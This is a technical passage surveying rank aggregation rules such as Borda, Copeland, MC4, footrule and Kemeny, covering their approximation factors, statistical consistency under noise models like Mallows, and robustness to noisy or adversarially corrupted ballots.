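For an upper bound, Freund and Williamson compare two ways of counting disagreement. Let D(r) be the cost of a ranking divided by the number of voters, and T(r) the number of majority arrows that r runs against. With c for Copeland's ranking and k for a Kemeny ranking, their argument comes down to three inequalities:

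- D(c) ≤ D(k) + T(c). Where c follows the majority on a pair, no ranking disagrees with fewer voters. Where it goes against the majority, it adds at most 1.
- T(c) ≤ 5T(k). Copeland is Borda applied to contests in which every majority counts as unanimous, and the theorem of Coppersmith and colleagues covers such contests.
- T(k) ≤ 2D(k). Running against an arrow means disagreeing with at least half the voters.

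Substituting gives D(c) ≤ 11D(k). Freund and Williamson included this proof so that some published bound would exist, and credited a better factor of 4 to a then-unpublished manuscript. Fagin, Kumar and colleagues later published that work in the journal article *An Algorithmic View of Voting* (2016).

*Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) gives a short proof of the factor 4 and extends Copeland to problems where some pairs have a fixed order. The proof assigns each item x the place J(x) = 1 + the number of items that beat x. Copeland sorts by J, so no ranking, including any ballot, has a smaller total gap to these places. The footrule distance from Copeland's ranking to a ballot is therefore at most twice the total gap between the ballot and J.

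An item x's position on a ballot is one plus the number of items above it, so it differs from J(x) by at most the number of opponents on which the ballot contradicts the majority. Each contradicted pair involves two items, so the total gap between a ballot and J is at most twice the number of contradicted pairs. Summed over all ballots, the number of contradicted pairs equals the sum of the minority sizes over all pairs, and every ranking has at least that much total disagreement with the ballots. The two doublings give the factor 4.

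The same paper lowers the factor from 11 to 9 for tournaments with weighted results that need not come from ballots. It also reaches a factor of 4 with a variant of Borda that requires more computation. A linear program first assigns each pair a fraction between 0 and 1, choosing the fractions that disagree least with the votes, subject to a condition that every ranking satisfies on any three items. The method then adds up each item's fractions, as Borda adds up vote shares. For plain Borda, Phung and Hamel still quote a factor of 5.

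### Markov chains

MC4 has performed well in experiments, but Freund and Williamson found a family of profiles on which its factor grows in proportion to the number of items. With the items numbered 1 to m, one group of m voters submits the order 1, 2, …, m. Another group of m voters submits the same order with item 1 moved to the bottom. One further voter submits the order 1, 2, …, m with the last quarter moved, as a block, to the top.

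With 100 items there are 201 voters, and at least 200 of them place the lower number first on every pair among items 2 to 100. The two large groups cancel out on item 1, so the single voter decides each of its contests. Item 1 beats items 2 to 75 and loses to items 76 to 100, each time by 101 to 100. The order 1 to 100 is a Kemeny ranking. Its total disagreement is 11,775, of which 100 × 99 comes from the second group and 25 × 75 from the single voter.

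Item 100 beats only item 1. Items 2 to 75 all lose to item 1, so the walk keeps returning there, and from there it can move only to the last 25 items. By the balance equation, item 100's share of the walk's time is 1/98 of item 1's. Item 75 beats 25 items, but the walk spends little time at any of them, so item 75's share is less than half of item 100's. MC4 therefore ranks item 100 above all the items from 51 to 75, although 200 of the 201 voters rank them the other way. Over the whole list, MC4 moves the last 25 items above others in 781 such pairs. Its ranking has a total disagreement of 167,198, which is 14.2 times the minimum. With 20 items the ratio is 3.7, and in general the minimum grows as m² while the total disagreement of MC4's ranking grows as m³.

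The walk makes this mistake because it treats a win by 101 to 100 like a win by 200 to 1, then weights the narrow win by the beaten item's large share. Copeland also ignores margins, but it gives every win equal weight. On the same 201 ballots, the total disagreement of its ranking is at most 2% above the minimum.

With n voters and m items, the total disagreement of MC4's ranking is at most m times the minimum. Freund and Williamson show that if the majority graph has a path from every item to every other, every ranking has a total disagreement of at least n(m − 1)/2. Each voter can disagree with a ranking on at most m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so no ranking's total exceeds nm(m − 1)/2, which is m times that lower bound. When the graph separates into groups, repeated MC4 puts the groups in the same order as the Kemeny rule, and the bound applies within each group.

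Local Kemenization, the finishing pass of Dwork and colleagues, repairs this family completely, because a majority supports each swap that moves a misplaced item back up past its neighbour. But the pass alone does not guarantee a total disagreement within a constant factor of the minimum. On the two ballots cdab and dbca, it leaves the starting order abcd unchanged, since each item ties with its neighbour. That order has a total disagreement of 9, against 3 for dcba. The same pattern on m items gives a ratio of m − 1.

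MC4 has a constant factor when its restart probability δ is near 1. The walk then mostly jumps to a uniformly random item, so every item's share is close to 1/m. Above Freund and Williamson's threshold of 1 − 1/(2m + 1), each share lies within 1/(2m²) of that value, so an item with more wins ranks higher regardless of which opponents it beat. MC4 then gives Copeland's ranking with ties broken, and so has Copeland's factor of 4.

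For 100 items the threshold is about 0.995, but the usual restart probability, δ = 0.15, already removes most of the damage in the 201-voter profile, where item 100 now finishes last, as it should. Restarts cap any item's share at 1/(δm), which limits how much an item can gain from a single win. However, Freund and Williamson do not prove a constant factor for values of δ this low.

For MC1, MC2 and MC3, the ratio of total disagreement to the minimum has no bound that depends only on the number of items. With 99 ballots abc and one cab, all three return acb, whose total disagreement is 100, against a minimum of 2 for abc. With 999 ballots abc and one cab, the ratio is 500.

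### What a factor tells a user

A guarantee is informative only if some rankings violate it. For each ballot and each pair of items, exactly one of a ranking and its reverse disagrees with the ballot, so their total disagreements add up to n · m(m − 1)/2. Since the reverse has at least the minimum disagreement, no ranking has more than this sum less the minimum. On the five-item profile the sum is 30 and the minimum is 8, so the worst possible ranking has a disagreement of 22, or 2.75 times the minimum. Borda's factor of 5 and Copeland's of 4 therefore rule out no rankings on this profile. If the Kemeny ranking disagrees with the voters on a sixth or more of their pairs, every ranking is within a factor of 5 of the minimum. The guarantees become informative when the voters largely agree, as in the profile on which MC4 fails.

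Total disagreement also weights all pairs equally, so a ranking with a low ratio can still put a poor candidate first. In the earlier example with five abc, three bca and three cba, footrule puts the Condorcet loser a first. Its ranking has a total disagreement of 15, against 13 for the Kemeny ranking bca, a ratio of only 1.15. For a user who needs a good winner, the Condorcet criteria are more informative than the approximation factor.

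A small worst-case factor does not show which rule is best to use. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy (2006) give a polynomial-time method for every factor above 1, but Freund and Williamson note that its running time is doubly exponential in 1/ε for a factor of 1 + ε. Ailon, Charikar and Newman reach a factor of 4/3 by solving a linear program and then sorting around randomly chosen items. None of the four rules matches these guarantees, and MC4 has the worst guarantee of the four but does well in practice.

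For a particular profile, the pairwise counts can give a tighter bound than the general factor. Dividing an output's total disagreement by the total size of the losing camps gives an upper limit on its ratio to the unknown minimum. In the 21-voter profile this limit is 47/41 for Borda, so its ranking is within 15% of the minimum. A program can also use the counts to compare the outputs of several rules and keep the one with the least disagreement. If footrule or the best single ballot is among them, the result has at most twice the minimum disagreement.

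Phung and Hamel tighten such limits by first settling pairs whose order is the same in every Kemeny ranking. One of their tests applies when x's margin over y exceeds the sum of the margins by which y beats other items. If a ranking placed y above x, moving y to just below x would lower the total disagreement. On the five-item profile, c beats d by a margin of 3, and d's only win is over e by a margin of 1, so every Kemeny ranking places c above d. In simulated profiles of 40 and 50 items with 4 to 20 voters, a stronger version of the test settled between 76% and 96% of pairs on average. If a ranking respects the settled pairs, only the remaining pairs can contribute to the gap between it and the optimum.

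## Recovering a true order from many noisy rankings

Approximation factors concern how far a ranking is from the ballots, but sometimes the goal is to recover a true order from them. For example, if people rank pictures by the number of dots in each, a true order exists, and a good rule finds it. A rule is statistically consistent for a given kind of noise if the probability that it returns the true order tends to 1 as the number of ballots grows.

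### Condorcet's problem and Young's solution

Condorcet imagined a voter who compares every pair of items, gets each comparison right with the same probability p above one half, and starts over if the answers form a cycle. The resulting rankings follow the Mallows model exactly, with phi = (1 − p)/p, so p = 2/3 corresponds to phi = 0.5.

Harvard's lecture notes *The Epistemic Approach to Voting* (2026) give an example in which thirteen voters prefer a to b by 8 to 5, b to c by 11 to 2 and c to a by 7 to 6. Condorcet's advice was to overrule the narrowest majority, which gives abc. The likelihoods support this, because abc contradicts 5 + 2 + 7 = 14 of the voters' pairwise preferences, while bca contradicts 16 and cab 22. At phi = 0.5, the thirteen ballots are four times as probable if the true order is abc as if it is bca.

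Condorcet found the most likely true order for two and three items, as Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) recount in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*. Two centuries later, Peyton Young solved the general case and showed that the most likely true order is the Kemeny ranking.

Maximum likelihood estimation is not always the most accurate rule. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, construct a small noise model in which another rule reaches a required accuracy with fewer votes. For the Mallows model, however, they prove that for any number of ballots, Kemeny with ties broken at random has the highest guaranteed probability of returning the whole true order.

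A user who wants only the best item may need a different rule. For example, three ballots rank the items abc and two rank them bca, and all six orders were equally likely beforehand. The table gives the probability of each order given these ballots.

| True order | Total distance to the ballots | phi = 0.5 | phi = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 4 | 55.4% | 30.9% |
| bac | 5 | 27.7% | 24.7% |
| bca | 6 | 13.9% | 19.8% |
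| acb | 9 | 1.7% | 10.1% |
| cab | 10 | 0.9% | 8.1% |
| cba | 11 | 0.4% | 6.5% |

The Kemeny ranking abc is the most likely order in both columns, but at phi = 0.8, b is more likely than a to be the true best item (44.5% against 41.0%). Borda puts b first, so it can be better than Kemeny's rule at identifying the best item, even under the model that justifies Kemeny's rule. Young pointed out that as phi approaches 1 and the ballots become very noisy, the item most likely to be the best is the Borda winner, which has the fewest pairwise votes against it.

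### Which rules are maximum likelihood estimates

Conitzer and Sandholm reversed Condorcet's question by starting from a rule and asking whether any noise model makes its output the maximum likelihood estimate. They required voters to err independently and with the same probabilities, because without independence every rule has some artificial model that does this.

Every scoring rule is the maximum likelihood estimator for some noise model. In one such model for Borda, with three items and the true order abc, the probability of a ballot is proportional to 3 to the power of a's points times 2 to the power of b's points. The weights are 18 for abc, 12 for bac, 9 for acb, 4 for bca, 3 for cab and 2 for cba. Multiplying the probabilities of all the ballots adds up each item's points in the exponent, so the likelihood is highest when the item with the most points has the largest base, which puts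 it first in the true order. In this model voters confuse a with b more often than b with c, and nothing in the Borda rule explains why.

More natural models make a ballot less likely the further it is from the true order. If a ballot's probability falls by a fixed factor for each unit of squared displacement from the true order, the most likely order is the one with the least total squared displacement, which is the Borda order. If the probability falls by a fixed factor for each unit of footrule distance, the most likely order is the footrule optimum.

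Copeland has no such model because it fails the merging test. If voters are independent, the probabilities of two groups' ballots multiply, so an order s that is the most likely truth given each group's ballots is also the most likely given all of them. A rule that returns s for each group but something else for both together is therefore not the maximum likelihood estimate for any model with independent voters. The two groups below show this failure without relying on ties in the output. Each entry gives the winner of a contest and its margin.

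| Contest | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | b by 4 | a by 2 | b by 2 |
| a against c | a by 2 | a by 2 | a by 4 |
| a against d | a by 2 | tie | a by 2 |
| a against e | a by 2 | tie | a by 2 |
| b against d | tie | b by 2 | b by 2 |
| b against e | tie | b by 2 | b by 2 |
| c against e | c by 2 | c by 2 | c by 4 |

The other three contests are ties throughout. In each group, wins minus losses are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 for a through e, so Copeland returns abcde. When the groups are combined, b scores 3 and a scores 2, so Copeland returns bacde. Ballots with these margins exist because two ballots can raise the margin of x over y by 2 without changing any other margin. One ballot ranks x first, y second and then the rest, and the other ranks the rest in reverse order, followed by x and then y.

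MC4 fails for the same reason. In the earlier example with groups of six and five voters, it ties all six rankings for the first group and returns abc for the second. A noise model that matched these outputs would make abc the single most likely order for all eleven voters, but MC4 ties all six rankings again. Conitzer and Sandholm also exclude ranked pairs, even though it uses the sizes of the majorities, accepting them from the largest down and skipping any that would complete a cycle.

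If a rule fails this test, some other rule is a better estimate under every noise model, but Copeland and MC4 may still find the true order without many more ballots.

### How many ballots each rule needs

Caragiannis and colleagues study pairwise-majority consistent rules, which return the majority order whenever the majority graph has no ties or cycles. Copeland and Kemeny are such rules. MC4 is too if it uses restarts or the repeated procedure, because it then satisfies the extended Condorcet criterion.

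All these rules recover the true order if each pair is ordered correctly by a majority of voters. Under the Mallows model, a voter's probability of ordering a pair correctly exceeds the probability of ordering it wrongly by at least (1 − phi)/(1 + phi), which is 1/3 at phi = 0.5. The probability that a given pair lacks a correct majority therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of ballots. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of ballots needed to get all of them right grows only with the logarithm of m.

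No rule can make the number of ballots needed grow more slowly. Each true order has m − 1 neighbours that differ from it by one swap of adjacent items. A profile of n ballots is at least phi^n times as likely under the true order as under a neighbour, so with too few ballots a rule cannot reliably tell the true order from its neighbours.

Plurality, which ranks items by their number of first places, does far worse. At phi = 0.5, each item is half as likely to come first on a ballot as the item just above it in the true order. Plurality can order the last two items only once some voters have put them first. The table compares these bounds for phi = 0.5 and a 95% chance of recovering the whole order.

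| Items | Every rule needs at least | Enough for Copeland, MC4 and Kemeny | Plurality needs at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 123 | 154 |
| 20 | 9 | 149 | 157,287 |
| 100 | 11 | 208 | 1.9 × 10²⁹ |

The third column uses a constant four times the one Caragiannis and colleagues give, because a ballot contributes between −1 and 1 to a margin, not between 0 and 1.

For Borda, they prove only that a number of ballots proportional to m² log m is enough. Two items adjacent in the true order differ by at least (1 − phi)/2 points per ballot on average, but a single ballot can shift the difference by as much as m − 1 points, and the proof allows for such shifts.

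Under the Mallows model, ballots rarely place an item far from its true position. Kahng, Lee and colleagues quote a bound on this by Mark Braverman and Elchanan Mossel in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, a study of voters with different true rankings. The probability that a ballot places an item s or more places above its true position is at most phi^s/(1 − phi), and the same bound holds for places below. Because the bound does not depend on the number of items, the spread of the difference in points between two neighbours stays bounded as items are added. The chance that Borda reverses them therefore falls exponentially with the number of ballots, at a rate that depends only on phi. Borda must order m − 1 neighbouring pairs correctly, so it too needs a number of ballots that grows only with the logarithm of m.

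A similar argument works for footrule-optimal aggregation, which Caragiannis and colleagues do not treat. For each place j, count the ballots that put each item in their top j. Moving an item from place j to place j + 1 raises its footrule cost by the number of ballots that have it in the top j, minus the number that do not. The total cost is therefore lowest when, for every j, the output's top j items are those with the highest counts for j. The true order is the only optimum if, for every j, its top j items all have higher counts than the rest.

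On a Mallows ballot, the item truly in place j is more likely to appear in the top j than the item truly in place j + 1. The difference in probability is at least (1 − phi) times the product (1 − phi)(1 − phi²)(1 − phi³)…. This bound is about 0.14 at phi = 0.5 for any number of items. Again, a number of ballots that grows with the logarithm of m is enough.

All four rules therefore have the best possible rate of growth on complete Mallows ballots. They can still differ by constant factors, and these bounds are too loose to determine which rule does best with, for example, twenty ballots.

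### Noise that does not follow the Mallows model

Real errors may not fit the Mallows formula, so Caragiannis and colleagues ask which rules are statistically consistent for whole classes of noise models. They call a noise model monotonic for a distance if rankings closer to the truth are always more probable, however quickly the probability falls with distance.

Given enough rankings, every pairwise-majority consistent rule finds the true order under all noise that is monotonic for a given distance if and only if the distance meets the following condition. For any ranking r, any radius and any pair of items, at least half the rankings within that radius of r must order the pair as r does. The Kendall tau distance, the footrule distance and the largest displacement of any one item all meet this condition.

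One item position-dominates another if, for every j from 1 to m − 1, more ballots have it in their top j than have the other there. A rule is position-dominance consistent if it returns the order of dominance whenever dominance ranks all the items. Scoring rules such as Borda have this property, and so does footrule, by the counting argument above. All position-dominance consistent rules are also statistically consistent for the same three distances.

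No rule belongs to both families. With four ballots abc, two bac, three bca and two cab, the majority order is abc, but the position-dominance order is bac. Borda and footrule return bac, while Copeland, MC4 and Kemeny return abc. Under any of the noise models just described, such conflicts disappear as ballots accumulate.

Some rules can fail under other distances. Suppose a ballot's probability depends only on how many items are out of place. The second-best and the worst item are then equally likely to appear first by mistake, so plurality cannot recover their order from any number of ballots. Borda still can, because each item is more likely to be in its true place than in any other, so average positions keep the true order.

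Noise can also make all four rules return the wrong order. Suppose the true order is bac and voters submit bac with probability 4/9, abc with 3/9 and acb with 2/9. The true order is the most common ballot, but a voter puts a first with probability 5/9. Borda, Copeland, footrule, MC4 and Kemeny all converge to abc.

In *Modal Ranking*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah use this example to show that no rule in either family is consistent for every distance. They prove that the modal ranking rule, which returns the most frequent ballot, does have this property. It is the only rule that does, apart from differences in tie-breaking, within a large family that covers most of the common voting rules.

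The modal rule's guarantee is of little use for most data sets. With twenty items and phi = 0.5, the true order appears on about one ballot in 300,000, whereas 149 ballots are enough for Copeland. With so few ballots, every ranking is likely to appear at most once, so the modal rule has no basis for choosing among them. The rule also violates monotonicity. It suits a company that asks millions of customers to rank a handful of products and doesn't know what kinds of errors they make.

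### Stochastic transitivity

Another approach makes no assumption about distances and looks only at the probability p(x, y) that a random voter ranks x above y. Le Caillec and colleagues give the two standard conditions, which apply to any three items:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: if p(x, y) and p(y, z) are both at least 1/2, then so is p(x, z).
- Strong stochastic transitivity: in the same case, p(x, z) is at least as large as the larger of p(x, y) and p(y, z).

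If no probability equals 1/2, the weak condition implies that the majorities of a very large electorate contain no cycle. *Beyond Kemeny Medians* (2026) notes that the Kemeny ranking of the whole population is then unique and matches Copeland's. MC4 converges to the same order. *Dimensionality Reduction and (Bucket) Ranking* (2018) cites a result from Anna Korba and colleagues that, when the probabilities stay at least a fixed distance from 1/2, the expected extra disagreement from computing the Kemeny ranking on a sample falls exponentially with sample size.

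Borda needs a stronger condition than weak transitivity to recover the true order. Suppose 60% of voters submit abc and 40% submit bca, the same proportions as in the earlier profile where Borda missed the Condorcet winner. Then p(a, b) = 0.6, p(b, c) = 1 and p(a, c) = 0.6, so weak transitivity holds. As the number of ballots grows, the probability that Borda returns bac approaches 1, while the probability that Copeland, MC4 and Kemeny return abc also approaches 1. More data therefore does not settle the disagreement.

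The strong condition fails here because it would require p(a, c) to be 1. When the condition holds, Borda agrees with the majority order. If x beats y, the condition implies that p(x, z) is at least p(y, z) for every third item z. Since x also wins their direct contest, it has the higher average score.

Footrule can return a different order even then. In the earlier profile of two ballots abc, three bac and two cab, it returns bac while the other rules return abc. These proportions give p(a, b) = 4/7 and p(a, c) = p(b, c) = 5/7, which satisfy the strong condition, and the disagreement persists however many ballots come in with the same proportions. This can happen because footrule depends on the items' positions in the ballots, while stochastic transitivity constrains only pairwise probabilities.

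### Data made of single comparisons

Many data sets contain pairwise comparisons instead of full rankings. In the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a common choice for such data, each item x has a strength w(x), and x beats y with probability w(x)/(w(x) + w(y)).

Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal proved in 2014 that a random walk called rank centrality converges to the right order under this model. Rank centrality is the version of MC3 for pairwise data, in which the chance of moving from x to y is proportional to the share of their comparisons that y won. It works because, when the walk spends time at each item in proportion to that item's strength, it moves from x to y as often as from y to x. Rajkumar and Agarwal also proved that ranking items by their average share of wins, which is Borda for pairwise data, converges under a weaker condition, that any item which usually beats another also has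 the higher average share. The 60/40 example violates this condition.

Nihar Shah and Martin Wainwright analysed a method that ranks items by the number of individual comparisons they win. They call it Copeland counting, but on complete ballots it is Borda. It recovers the top k items once the gap in average win probability between the kth and the next item is large enough for the amount of data, and no method can succeed with a gap smaller by more than a constant factor. The theorem needs no other assumption about the win probabilities because it defines the true order by average win probability, so in the 60/40 example the order to recover is bac. The theorem does assume that every pair is equally likely to be compared.

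In 2015, Rajkumar, Agarwal and two colleagues gave methods for cases where majority preferences form cycles. Some place the items with the most majority wins at the top, and others place there the items where a random walk based on majority preferences, like MC4's, spends the most time. Scaled footrule appears to have no comparable guarantee.

### Being close instead of exactly right

With few ballots, even the most likely order is probably wrong, so De Weerdt, Gerding and Stein (2016), in *Minimising the Rank Aggregation Error*, look for the ranking with the smallest expected Kendall tau distance to the truth. Their simplest example has three items and one voter, who reports only that a is above b. The orders abc, acb and cab fit this report equally well, so they tie under the Kemeny rule. If each is equally likely to be the truth, the expected distance is 2/3 for acb and 1 for the other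 two. Copeland, scored by wins minus losses, returns acb because it puts c, which has no comparisons, in the middle.

In one simulation study, 5 to 50 voters ranked six items with Mallows noise at phi = 0.5, and each item was missing from a ballot with probability 0.7. The Kemeny ranking was on average about half a pair farther from the truth than the best possible ranking. Copeland did clearly better than Kemeny and sometimes matched the optimum. The simulations also included scaled footrule and three versions of Borda for incomplete ballots, but not MC4. Results were similar on real data in which people ranked pictures by their number of dots.

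The missing items probably explain much of Copeland's advantage. A ballot contains a given pair of items with probability 0.09, so ten voters compare each pair 0.9 times on average. Many rankings then tie or nearly tie under Kemeny, and the rule does not favor a central one. The short paper does not report how many simulated elections each average covers. Its result is good evidence that Copeland can beat Kemeny on sparse ballots, but the simulations cover only one noise level and one rate of missing items.

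With complete ballots too, the most likely order can differ from the order with the smallest expected distance from the truth. When three ballots are abc and two are bca, at phi = 0.8, a majority prefers a to b and the most likely order is abc. Borda's order, bac, has a slightly smaller expected distance from the truth, 1.08 compared with 1.10 for abc.

This example also contradicts a theorem in the paper. De Weerdt and colleagues state that swapping two neighbours lowers the expected error exactly when a majority prefers the new order. If so, every swap in local Kemenization, the finishing pass of Dwork and colleagues, would lower the expected error. Here a majority supports the swap from bac to abc, but the swap raises the error. At phi = 0.5, the value in their simulations, the same swap lowers it. The pass did improve most of the rules they tested, although it leaves a Kemeny ranking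 unchanged because no majority prefers to swap two neighbours there. The pass is sensible when noise is moderate and ballots are sparse, but when ballots are very noisy, a narrow majority can be less informative than the positions of the items.

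## How small errors and corrupted rankings change the result

A profile can contain errors whether or not a true order exists. Clerks miscopy ballots, fake accounts add rankings, and programs that predict people's preferences get some of them wrong. The relevant test is whether a rule returns the same output for the damaged profile as for the intact one.

Suppose most voters submit the order x1, x2, …, xm and a hostile share submits x2, x3, …, xm, x1. Under Borda, each honest ballot puts x1 one point ahead of x2, and each hostile ballot puts x2 ahead of x1 by m − 1 points. Borda therefore reverses x1 and x2 once the hostile share exceeds 1/m, or a tenth of the voters when there are ten items. Copeland, MC4 and the Kemeny rule return the honest order as long as the hostile share is below one half, because the honest voters then win every pairwise contest. Footrule does too, because each item's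 median position is then its honest position.

The damage under Borda is gradual, whereas under the other rules it happens all at once. With ten items, x1 takes the following places:

| Hostile share | Borda | Copeland, MC4, footrule, Kemeny |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1st | 1st |
| 15% | 2nd | 1st |
| 25% | 3rd | 1st |
| 35% | 4th | 1st |
| 45% | 5th | 1st |
| 55% | 6th | 10th |

When voters are split almost evenly, Borda is steadier than the other rules. Suppose 51 of 100 voters rank x first among ten items and 49 rank it last, while all 100 agree on the order y1, y2, …, y9 of the others. If two of the 51 move x to last, x falls from 1st to 10th under Copeland, MC4, footrule and Kemeny, but only from 5th to 6th under Borda. No change to two ballots can make Borda reverse more than one pair here, because two ballots can shift the gap between two items' average positions by at most 0.36, and the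 only gap smaller than that is the 0.10 between x and y5.

Borda is vulnerable to a small minority that submits extreme ballots, while Copeland, footrule and MC4 are vulnerable when voters are almost evenly split over one item.

### One random swap on one ballot

Procaccia, Rosenschein and Kaminka (2007), in *On the Robustness of Preference Aggregation in Noisy Environments*, consider the smallest possible error, a swap of two neighbouring items on one ballot. They limit errors to neighbours because a program can detect an error between non-neighbouring items. If a computer stores a ballot as one bit for each pair of items, a wrong bit for two non-neighbouring items produces a cycle, while a wrong bit for two neighbours produces another valid ranking.

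With n voters and m items, there are n(m − 1) ways to swap two adjacent items in one voter's ranking. The robustness of a rule is the probability that its winner stays the same after one such swap chosen at random, on the profile where this probability is smallest. Robustness is below 1 for any rule that elects different items on different profiles. A series of swaps can turn any profile into any other, so at least one swap must change the winner.

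| Rule | Robustness | With ten items |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | at least (m − 2)/(m − 1) | at least 88.9% |
| Bucklin (best median position) | at least (m − 2)/(m − 1) | at least 88.9% |
| Copeland | at most 1/(m − 1) | at most 11.1% |
| Borda | at most 1/m | at most 10% |

The bound for Borda comes from ballots that are rotations of one order, such as abc, bca and cab. All items have the same score, so a tie-break picks the winner. A swap gives one item an extra point, so that item wins alone. The old winner still wins only if it is the item that moves up, which happens in 1/m of the swaps.

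In the example for Copeland, the voters come in pairs with opposite rankings, so every contest is a tie. A single swap then gives one item the only majority win. The same swap changes MC4's result, because the random walk spends the most time at the item with the only win. MC4's robustness is therefore also at most 1/(m − 1).

Footrule is less sensitive to swaps on the rotated ballots. After a swap between places p − 1 and p, the promoted item only has to finish in the top p − 1 places and the demoted item below them. With ten items, the old winner is still tied for first after 81% of the swaps. Footrule could do worse on another profile, so 81% is only an upper limit on its robustness.

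High robustness in this sense is not always good, because a rule can achieve it by ignoring most of what the voters report. Plurality does well because only a swap between first and second place can affect it, and that is one of the nine possible swaps on a ten-item ballot. Borda and Copeland score low because of profiles in which every item was tied beforehand, so the swap overturned an arbitrary choice. The measure also covers only the winner. Procaccia and colleagues prove that a rule's robustness to several independent swaps is at least its one-swap robustness raised to the power of the number of swaps. For plurality with ten items and ten swaps, this lower bound is only 31%.

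### Noise around each voter's own ranking

Kahng and colleagues study random errors on every ballot. Their application is a service that assigns food donations to charities. Each donor, recipient, volunteer and employee makes about 100 pairwise choices, from which a program learns to predict how that person would rank hundreds of possible recipients. A voting rule then combines the predicted rankings. The predictions are right on about 90% of pairs, and the designers want the rule to return the same result as it would for the people's actual rankings.

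In their model, each voter has a true ranking, which may differ from other voters' rankings, and the rule receives a Mallows ballot centred on it. Their theorem for Borda concerns two items whose average scores on the true ballots differ by 2s points. Borda can reverse their order only if the average score of at least one item shifts by s points or more, which requires errors in that item's position to total at least ns places across the n voters. By Braverman and Mossel's bound, large shifts on a single Mallows ballot are rare. Multiplying that bound over the voters, and counting the ways to divide ns places among them, gives a bound on the probability of a reversal that falls exponentially with n once s is large enough.

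With 100 voters and phi = 0.5, the bound on the chance of a reversal is useless for a gap of 12 points but falls below 10⁻¹⁶ for a gap of 14 points. It does not depend on the number of items. Kahng and colleagues restate the result in terms of prediction accuracy, which they treat as the chance of correctly ordering two items κ places apart. In these terms, the gap that Borda needs grows only slightly faster than κ.

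In their simulations, much smaller gaps in average score were safe. They drew true rankings of 40 items for 100 voters, added Mallows noise with the same phi, and recorded how often Borda reversed each pair. When all the true rankings came from a single Mallows model, Borda reversed no pairs for phi up to 0.3. At phi = 0.4 the error rate stayed below 1% even for the closest pairs. At phi = 0.9 it approached one half for the closest pairs, but still fell quickly as the gap grew. The pattern was the same when the true rankings were a mixture of two opposed groups. The simulations tested only Borda, so they cannot show that it is better than Copeland or footrule.

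The comparison relies on a second theorem, which covers pairwise-majority consistent rules such as Copeland, Kemeny and MC4 with restarts. For every phi between 0 and 1 and any number of items that is three or more, there are profiles with large majorities and no cycles on which adding noise almost certainly changes the output of every such rule.

The profile in the proof has the same form as the 51 to 49 example. A majority ranks x first and y1 second, and everyone else ranks y1 first and x last. At phi = 0.5, noise swaps x and y1 on a third of the majority's ballots. With ten items, noise puts x above y1 on fewer than 1% of the other ballots. Almost all the errors on this pair therefore count against x, and in a large electorate y1 beats x unless more than about three quarters of the voters truly rank x first.

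In a very large electorate that splits 51% to 49%, noise at phi = 0.5 moves x from first place to fifth under Copeland, MC4 and Kemeny. The same happens under footrule, although neither theorem covers it. Borda ranks x fifth on both the true and the noisy ballots.

Kahng and colleagues note that the two theorems are not directly comparable, because one assumes a large gap in Borda points and the other a large majority. Noise can reverse the Borda order of two items without reversing the majority between them. Suppose 55% of voters rank a first and b second among ten items, and 45% rank b fifth and a sixth. Item a has the majority and the higher Borda score. Noise at phi = 0.5 shrinks the average gap between first and second place from 1 to 0.66, because the item in first place can only move down. The gap between fifth and sixth place shrinks to 0.87. On the noisy ballots b therefore gains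 0.45 × 0.87 = 0.39 points per voter and a gains 0.55 × 0.66 = 0.36, so in a large electorate Borda ranks b above a, although 52% of the noisy ballots still rank a above b.

Random noise can therefore change the result under either kind of rule. Borda is safe when the items are several points apart, but a large majority alone does not give majority rules the same protection. This is a good reason to prefer Borda for the food service, where voters differ and the errors come from a prediction model. It is a weaker reason when voters share one true order, since Copeland, MC4, footrule and Kemeny all converge to that order under Mallows noise.

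Steven Heilman conjectured in 2022 that Borda has the highest noise stability among rules that give every item an equal chance, give no single voter much influence and never elect a Condorcet loser. Noise stability is the probability that the winner stays the same when each voter picks a ranking uniformly at random and noise then corrupts the ballots. Copeland, MC4 and Kemeny never elect a Condorcet loser, so the conjecture would place Borda above them. It does not cover footrule, which can elect one. The conjecture follows from an older one, that plurality is the most stable rule when the Condorcet loser condition is dropped. The Borda conjecture is known to hold only for three items and noise so strong that the corrupted ballots are nearly unrelated to the originals. If the rule must instead elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, Heilman has no candidate for the most stable rule.

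### The smallest corruption that moves the output

Random noise changes ballots in all directions, but an attacker can choose which ballots to change and how. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, measure resistance to such attacks with a breakdown function, which gives the smallest share of ballots an attacker must change to move the output at least a given distance. Statisticians usually summarise an estimator's robustness by one number, the smallest share of bad data that can push it to infinity. Rankings are never infinitely far apart, so the whole function is needed.

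The two opening examples show that the functions of two rules can cross, so none of the five rules is the most robust on every profile. On a unanimous profile of ten items, an attacker can reverse a pair under Borda with just over 10% of the ballots, but needs half of them under Copeland, MC4, footrule or Kemeny. On the 51 to 49 profile, 2% of the ballots reverse nine of the 45 pairs under these four rules, but at most one pair under Borda.

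Goibert and colleagues make a similar point about rules that minimise total distance to the ballots. They plot bounds on the breakdown functions for Kemeny, Borda and footrule on one distribution over rankings of four items, and no distance does best across the whole plot. The plot alone does not establish how the rules compare, because it shows only lower bounds for Borda and footrule. In the same example, corrupting less than 5% of the distribution can reverse more than half of the pairs in the Kemeny ranking.

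Their attack on the Kemeny rule takes ballots that match the Kemeny ranking r and replaces them with the exact reverse of r. If there are M pairs of items, each changed ballot adds M − 2q to the total disagreement of a ranking that differs from r on q pairs. Rankings close to r become worse and rankings far from it become better, until one of the distant rankings has the least disagreement. The attack needs few ballots if a distant ranking was already almost as good as r, as it is when the voters are nearly indifferent among all the rankings, and also on the 51 to 49 profile.

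An attack also needs a smaller share of hostile voters when the honest voters disagree. The table gives results for seven items in two large electorates. The honest voters are unanimous in one, and their ballots follow the Mallows model with phi = 0.6 in the other. The hostile voters replace randomly chosen honest ones and submit whichever ballot does the most harm. Each entry is the hostile share above which the output changes.

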